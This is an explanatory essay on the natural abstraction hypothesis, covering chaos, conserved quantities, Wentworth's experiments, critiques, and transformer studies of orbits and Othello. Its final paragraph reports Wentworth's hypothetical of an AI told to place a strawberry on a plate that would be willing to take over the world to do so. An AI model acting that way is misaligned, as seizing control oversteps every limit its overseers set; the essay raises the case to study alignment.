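The choice of variables can matter much more than the size of the cells. Halving the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given quantity of gas, so it doesn't change the predicted temperature or pressure. But in the linear chain, measuring individual particles with limited precision shows their velocities settling into the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. Measuring the normal modes of the same chain, also with limited precision, shows 1,000 energies that never change.

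The spin-echo experiment, which Erwin Hahn first reported in 1950, shows how an observer can recover order that seems lost. The atomic nuclei in a sample act like tiny magnets, and a radio pulse makes them rotate in step, so that together they produce a measurable signal. The magnetic field is slightly uneven, so some nuclei rotate faster than others. If two of them differ by 100 turns a second, they are half a turn apart after 5 milliseconds. The nuclei soon point in all directions and the signal disappears.

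In the usual modern version, the experimenter then applies a second pulse that flips the nuclei over, putting the fast ones behind the slow ones by the amount they had been ahead. The fast nuclei catch up, and the signal returns. If the second pulse comes 10 milliseconds after the first, the echo appears 10 milliseconds after the second. Until then, the order survives in the relation between each nucleus's direction and its speed of rotation, where an observer who recorded only the total signal would miss it. The information in Wentworth's two matching coins is hidden in the same way.

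The experiment is weaker evidence about billiards, because the nuclei go out of step by dephasing, as the modes of the linear chain do, and chaos has little to do with it. Producing an echo on the billiard table would require reversing the velocity of every ball, and any error in the reversal would grow as the balls retraced their paths. In the earlier example, where each collision multiplies an error by four, undoing ten collisions would magnify it about a millionfold. Slight disturbances that spoil a spin echo only gradually would therefore ruin a billiard echo almost at once.

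Wentworth responds to the worry that the result depends on the observer by arguing that every observer has limited precision and that energy is conserved no matter who measures it. Aliens who described physics very differently would still have to respect conservation of energy, at least implicitly, or their predictions would be wrong. This argument is convincing about energy but less convincing about which information chaos destroys, since two observers with limited precision could still measure different variables.

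A large system can reach equilibrium without chaos, but chaos makes the resulting summary depend less on the observer. In a strongly chaotic system, better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, and mixing leaves no practical choice of coarse variables useful for forecasting except those built from conserved quantities. In a regular system, a forecaster may need to keep one number or a thousand, depending on the choice of variables.

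### Prediction and control

All of this concerns an observer who watches without interfering. Heninger's pinball calculation shows how severe the limits on such an observer are. Suppose two possible paths of the ball are a small distance d apart when they reach a disk of radius R. They strike its surface at points whose angles differ by at least d/R, and because the ball rebounds at the angle at which it arrives, the outgoing paths differ by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap is at least

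(2L/R) d

which is 5d for Heninger's disks, and so gives the limit of about 12 bounces mentioned earlier.

If a launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path can be predicted for only three or four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people within that range, but not beyond it.

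People nevertheless become very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the disks where its motion is chaotic. In an online discussion of the essay, a critic objected that this concession defeats the larger conclusion, because the calculation limits how far ahead anyone can forecast an untouched ball but doesn't limit the score.

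A machine that could measure and nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. If each correction reduced the error to a tenth of a millimetre, a ball heading for the middle of the next disk would arrive about half a millimetre off, and the next correction would reduce the error again before it could grow further. The critic's example is fusion reactors, where fast control systems confine a highly chaotic plasma. Sensitivity also helps a controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect a few bounces later.

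Control therefore changes which information is worth keeping. Someone who only forecasts the distant future can ignore the ball's position among the disks and keep only its energy. A player needs the current position to act, and may be able to keep it useful by catching the ball. A ball held on a raised flipper stays there until the player releases it, so its position predicts where the next shot will begin. If the ball had kept moving, chaos would soon have made that position useless for prediction.

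## Whether the argument reaches human concepts and AI systems

Energy is an easy case for Wentworth's billiard-table argument because a conservation law guarantees that it lasts, but no such law exists for trees, windows or justice. The argument can help with AI alignment only if concepts like these are enough like energy that a mind very different from a human one would form them too.

### Why alignment researchers care

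People value trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares where particular particles are. An engineer who wants an AI system to protect a forest must therefore attach that goal to whatever represents trees in the system's model of the world. Finding that representation is the problem of ontology identification. In the worst case, the system predicts the forest accurately but uses concepts no human would recognise, so the engineer has nothing to attach the goal to.

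Wentworth hopes that this case is rare. If "tree" is a short summary of the information that lasts, a capable system needs it for the same reason that it needs to know a gas's energy to predict the gas. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, could then use a mathematical description of such summaries to work out what to look for. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) agree that it matters a great deal whether AI systems form human concepts by default. They suggest that if the systems don't, researchers may need to put more effort into making them use those concepts.

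Wentworth finds some support in how people learn words. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 objects into those a word covers and those it doesn't. Each labelled example rules out only half of the remaining ways, so a learner who considered every possibility would need to see all 1,000 objects labelled. People manage with a few examples, so they must be choosing from a far smaller set of meanings. But that set could come from the human brain as easily as from the world, which is why Jenner and colleagues regard similarities between human minds as weak evidence about all minds.

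### The 2021 project

In Wentworth's project, the three claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis are called abstractability (short summaries exist), human-compatibility (human concepts are mostly such summaries) and convergence (many kinds of mind learn them).

Wentworth proposed to test the first two claims by simulating realistic systems in detail, measuring how large the summaries were and checking whether people recognised what they contained. For the third, he would train networks in simulated environments whose summaries he already knew. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard form. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and see whether it returned things like trees and cars.

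The first experiment, *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), used a random network of 50,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus noise. The network lay on a flat surface, so most pairs of variables were far apart. Wentworth picked two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables and calculated a table of how each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. In a linear network like this, the number of independent patterns in the table equals the number of variables a complete summary needs. At most seven patterns stood out from rounding error, and probably only three.

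He then compared the first region with a third one elsewhere in the network. About three patterns stood out again, and two of them matched patterns from the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. Observers in two different places would therefore keep much the same summary of the region. When Wentworth enlarged the region, the summary stayed the same size, even though the number of variables on the region's boundary grew.

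The result depends on how the network is built. With weaker connections, noise wiped out everything over long distances, and with stronger ones the whole network moved together. Wentworth chose a strength on the border between the two, where he expected interesting behaviour. In networks with only a few steps between any two variables, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched less reliably. The experiment supports abstractability in one artificial setting. It could not test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

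Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region of their behaviour as approximately linear. This failed because chaos needs both growing errors and the folding described earlier, and a small region doesn't show the folding. Suppose the angle of a pointer on a dial doubles every hour, starting again from zero whenever it completes a turn. An error of one degree would grow to 512 degrees in nine hours, which is more than a full turn, so a forecaster couldn't tell where the pointer is.

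A colony of cells that doubles every hour has the same linear approximation as the pointer over a short stretch, but a count that starts within 1% of the truth stays within 1%. The pointer's position becomes unpredictable only because the dial wraps round, and an observer must look at the whole dial to see that it does. Wentworth reported in September 2021 that the approach was a dead end and that he had gone back to theory, which produced the Telephone Theorem.

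A reader later ran into similar trouble when testing a related idea of Wentworth's, that a linear analysis of simulated objects might pick out the objects people recognise, provided the simulation wasn't chaotic. With hundreds of particles, the calculated sensitivities grew enormously even for an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth suspected that the stable-looking objects were chaotic at the microscopic scale.

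### Accuracy, genes and justice

One reader of the billiards essay pointed out that a physical summary of a printed page can easily include its weight of 72 grams or the extra ink in one corner. It is much harder to see how the summary would include "humorous" or "accurate". If the page describes an ancient event and all other evidence of it has vanished, the page's accuracy may make no predictable difference to the future, but people can still ask whether the page is accurate.

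Wentworth replied that chaos in physical systems "definitely does not get us all human abstractions". He claimed to cover them all only with the wider idea of information relevant far away. In his view, "accurate" describes how well someone's model of the world corresponds to the world, so the system it summarises has to include the model as well as the page. That may be right, but it goes well beyond the billiards example. Wentworth has not named the quantity that lasts and the process that erases the rest for "accurate", as he could for the gas.

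Another reader observed that living things resist chaos. Cells copy genes digitally, so a small genetic difference can affect a person for life, and someone who wants to keep a possession can lock the door. Wentworth answered that genes and agency are good abstractions, since a summary can describe a small part of a system. But a gene sequence lasts because organisms keep copying it, not because physics conserves it, and many copies exist at once. In a world full of related trees, one tree's genetic sequence helps to predict many of the others. Wentworth noted elsewhere that if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its sequence would predict nothing far away.

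This reply also allows for human conventions. Wentworth accepted that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps predict what they do. Justice may be such a concept. A commenter on the 2021 project argued that it depends on people's innate social instincts, which came from a long and probably chaotic evolutionary history. If so, an AI system would have to learn about justice from people rather than arrive at the same concept independently from the physics of its environment.

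Wentworth allows that a mind's needs and values affect which concepts it uses. For example, a tribe on a tropical island may never need the concept "snow". But he expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, with no continuous range of slightly different versions of "tree", so an approximate description would be enough to pick out the right one.

A reader's example from Polynesian navigation shows how far human concepts can differ. Traditional navigators track their progress between two islands by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators found Western maps extremely hard to understand. Both groups had human brains and knew the same ocean, but their tools and methods gave them different concepts.

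*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes two AI systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first formed the concept "blue", most people would blame the second system's camera and keep the hypothesis. That seems reasonable, but if differences in sensors, needs and goals can all explain a missing concept, the hypothesis predicts little about an AI system that differs from people in all three.

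### What the mathematics leaves out

Wentworth had written that long-distance summaries were "basically proven" to be small, apart from some details. Jenner and colleagues objected that none of his theorems addressed the size of the summaries. They also found no theorem showing that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions are discrete. Wentworth largely agreed. He had assumed from his experience of physics that deterministic constraints would be few in practice, and he conceded that this was "arguably not true in general at all". This left open the gap he had acknowledged in the billiards essay.

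Another difficulty is that the shared information depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, each with its own small random error. Either position reveals roughly where the other particle is, so the two positions share information. A physicist could equally describe the pair by their average position and the distance between them. These two numbers can be independent, in which case they share no information. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which favours describing each small patch of space separately. Jenner answered that physicists also use centres of mass, even for large groups of particles.

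The theorems also measure information without accounting for how hard it is to extract. An AI system could contain all the information in a human concept but, like an encrypted file, hold it in a form that no practical method could read. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said that the problem had become his main line of work.

The Telephone Theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance, while useful concepts capture what matters at intermediate distances. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a turning gear, whose speed is worth knowing a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy.

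Soares hoped that "window" would turn out to be, like "energy", a concept that even a superintelligence needs. Besides his objection about infinite limits, he worried that the proposed definition was circular. It seemed to define "window" as whatever one can learn about a forgotten window from the other windows, which already requires knowing which things are windows. Soares still liked the direction of the research, but he suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include many other concepts. A mind's design, training and goals would then determine which of these it used.

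### Networks that predict planets

Planetary orbits offer a direct test, because physicists know both the laws and the conserved quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

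The team then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out the planet's distance from the sun. The same search found the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

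Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the way the network received positions. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear formula can recover the coordinates from the trained codes with an R² of only about 0.86. The network's predictions were so accurate, however, that it may have stored the coordinates in a more complicated form.

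Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that their networks learned to correct errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With two positions, the network's internal activity encoded the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, and the network instead encoded the shape of the orbit, with an R² of about 0.998. The shape measurements were the ellipse's long and short half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and whose length shows how elongated the orbit is.

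The paper presents these as facts about geometry, but they are also constants of the motion. The long half-axis, a, fixes the planet's energy per unit mass,

E = −GM/2a

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. The two half-axes together give the size of the angular momentum. The network with the longer memory had therefore learned conserved quantities from raw positions, although its training rewarded only prediction. It also made better long-range forecasts than the network that saw two positions, as Wentworth's argument would suggest.

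But chaos played no part in this, because a single planet's orbit is regular. The conserved quantities also barely condense the planet's state. For motion in a plane, that state is four numbers, and the conserved quantities fix three of them, leaving only the planet's position along its orbit.

The comparison between the two networks is less favourable to convergence. Two exact positions a known short time apart are enough to determine the whole orbit, so either network could in principle have computed both the force and the ellipse. The networks were of the same type and trained on the same kind of data, yet which description they represented most clearly depended on the length of their memory. Information theory alone would not capture this difference, as Jenner and colleagues warned.

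### Shared data or a shared world

Jenner and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons of separately trained networks, which gave mixed results. Image classifiers often develop similar internal features and learn to recognise examples in a similar order. But different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and in a 2023 study, networks learning a mathematical task developed different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

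Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on records of 20 million games of the board game Othello, then gave them new tasks that depended on the board. A network that had learned to track the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained transformer's 0.71, although training did improve the other four types.

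All five networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the team had a network reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal moves right. The networks had converged on a summary that suited their shared task of predicting the next move but left out parts of the board that a player would need to plan several moves ahead.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this result. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different shape. Similarly, minds may form matching concepts because they share data, sensors, physical scale and training pressures, and the match could disappear if any of these changes. The 2026 philosophical critique discussed earlier makes a similar point about today's AI models,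 which learn largely from text and images that people made at a human scale.

Human-made data cannot explain every match. The networks trained on simulated orbits saw no human writing or photographs, yet some of them learned quantities that physicists use. Biology provides another case. Jenner and colleagues quote a survey by Jan Kirchner which reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to shapes at a particular angle. But the arrangement of these neurons differs between species, and detecting an edge is much simpler than understanding an abstract concept such as justice.

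Shared data also doesn't guarantee close agreement. Image classifiers and people usually agree on what is an apple, but a change to the photograph that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label it a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers to the same picture at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, the changes that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. The match with human concepts therefore depended on the classifier's design as well as its data.

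One commenter on that essay replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to nearly every mind. If so, the two hypotheses make similar predictions about simple physical concepts. Their predictions about moral concepts differ more, since a concept of goodness that depends on human data and a particular training method could match ours in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones.

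### Finding a concept and using it

Even if an AI system has a human concept, researchers have to find it. Liu and colleagues could test for force because Newton had already identified it, and they note that their method requires knowing in advance what to look for. The abstraction thermometer was meant to remove that requirement. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network relies on it. Vafa and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to read several quantities from the same internal activity, and that the standard tests cannot show which of them the network uses.

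A system that has the right concept may still pursue something else. The natural abstraction hypothesis covers how minds describe the world but not what they want. Wentworth gave the example of an AI system told to put a strawberry on a plate. Given a precise definition of "strawberry", the system would produce a real strawberry rather than an object that merely fit a faulty description, but he wrote that it would still be willing to take over the world to do so.
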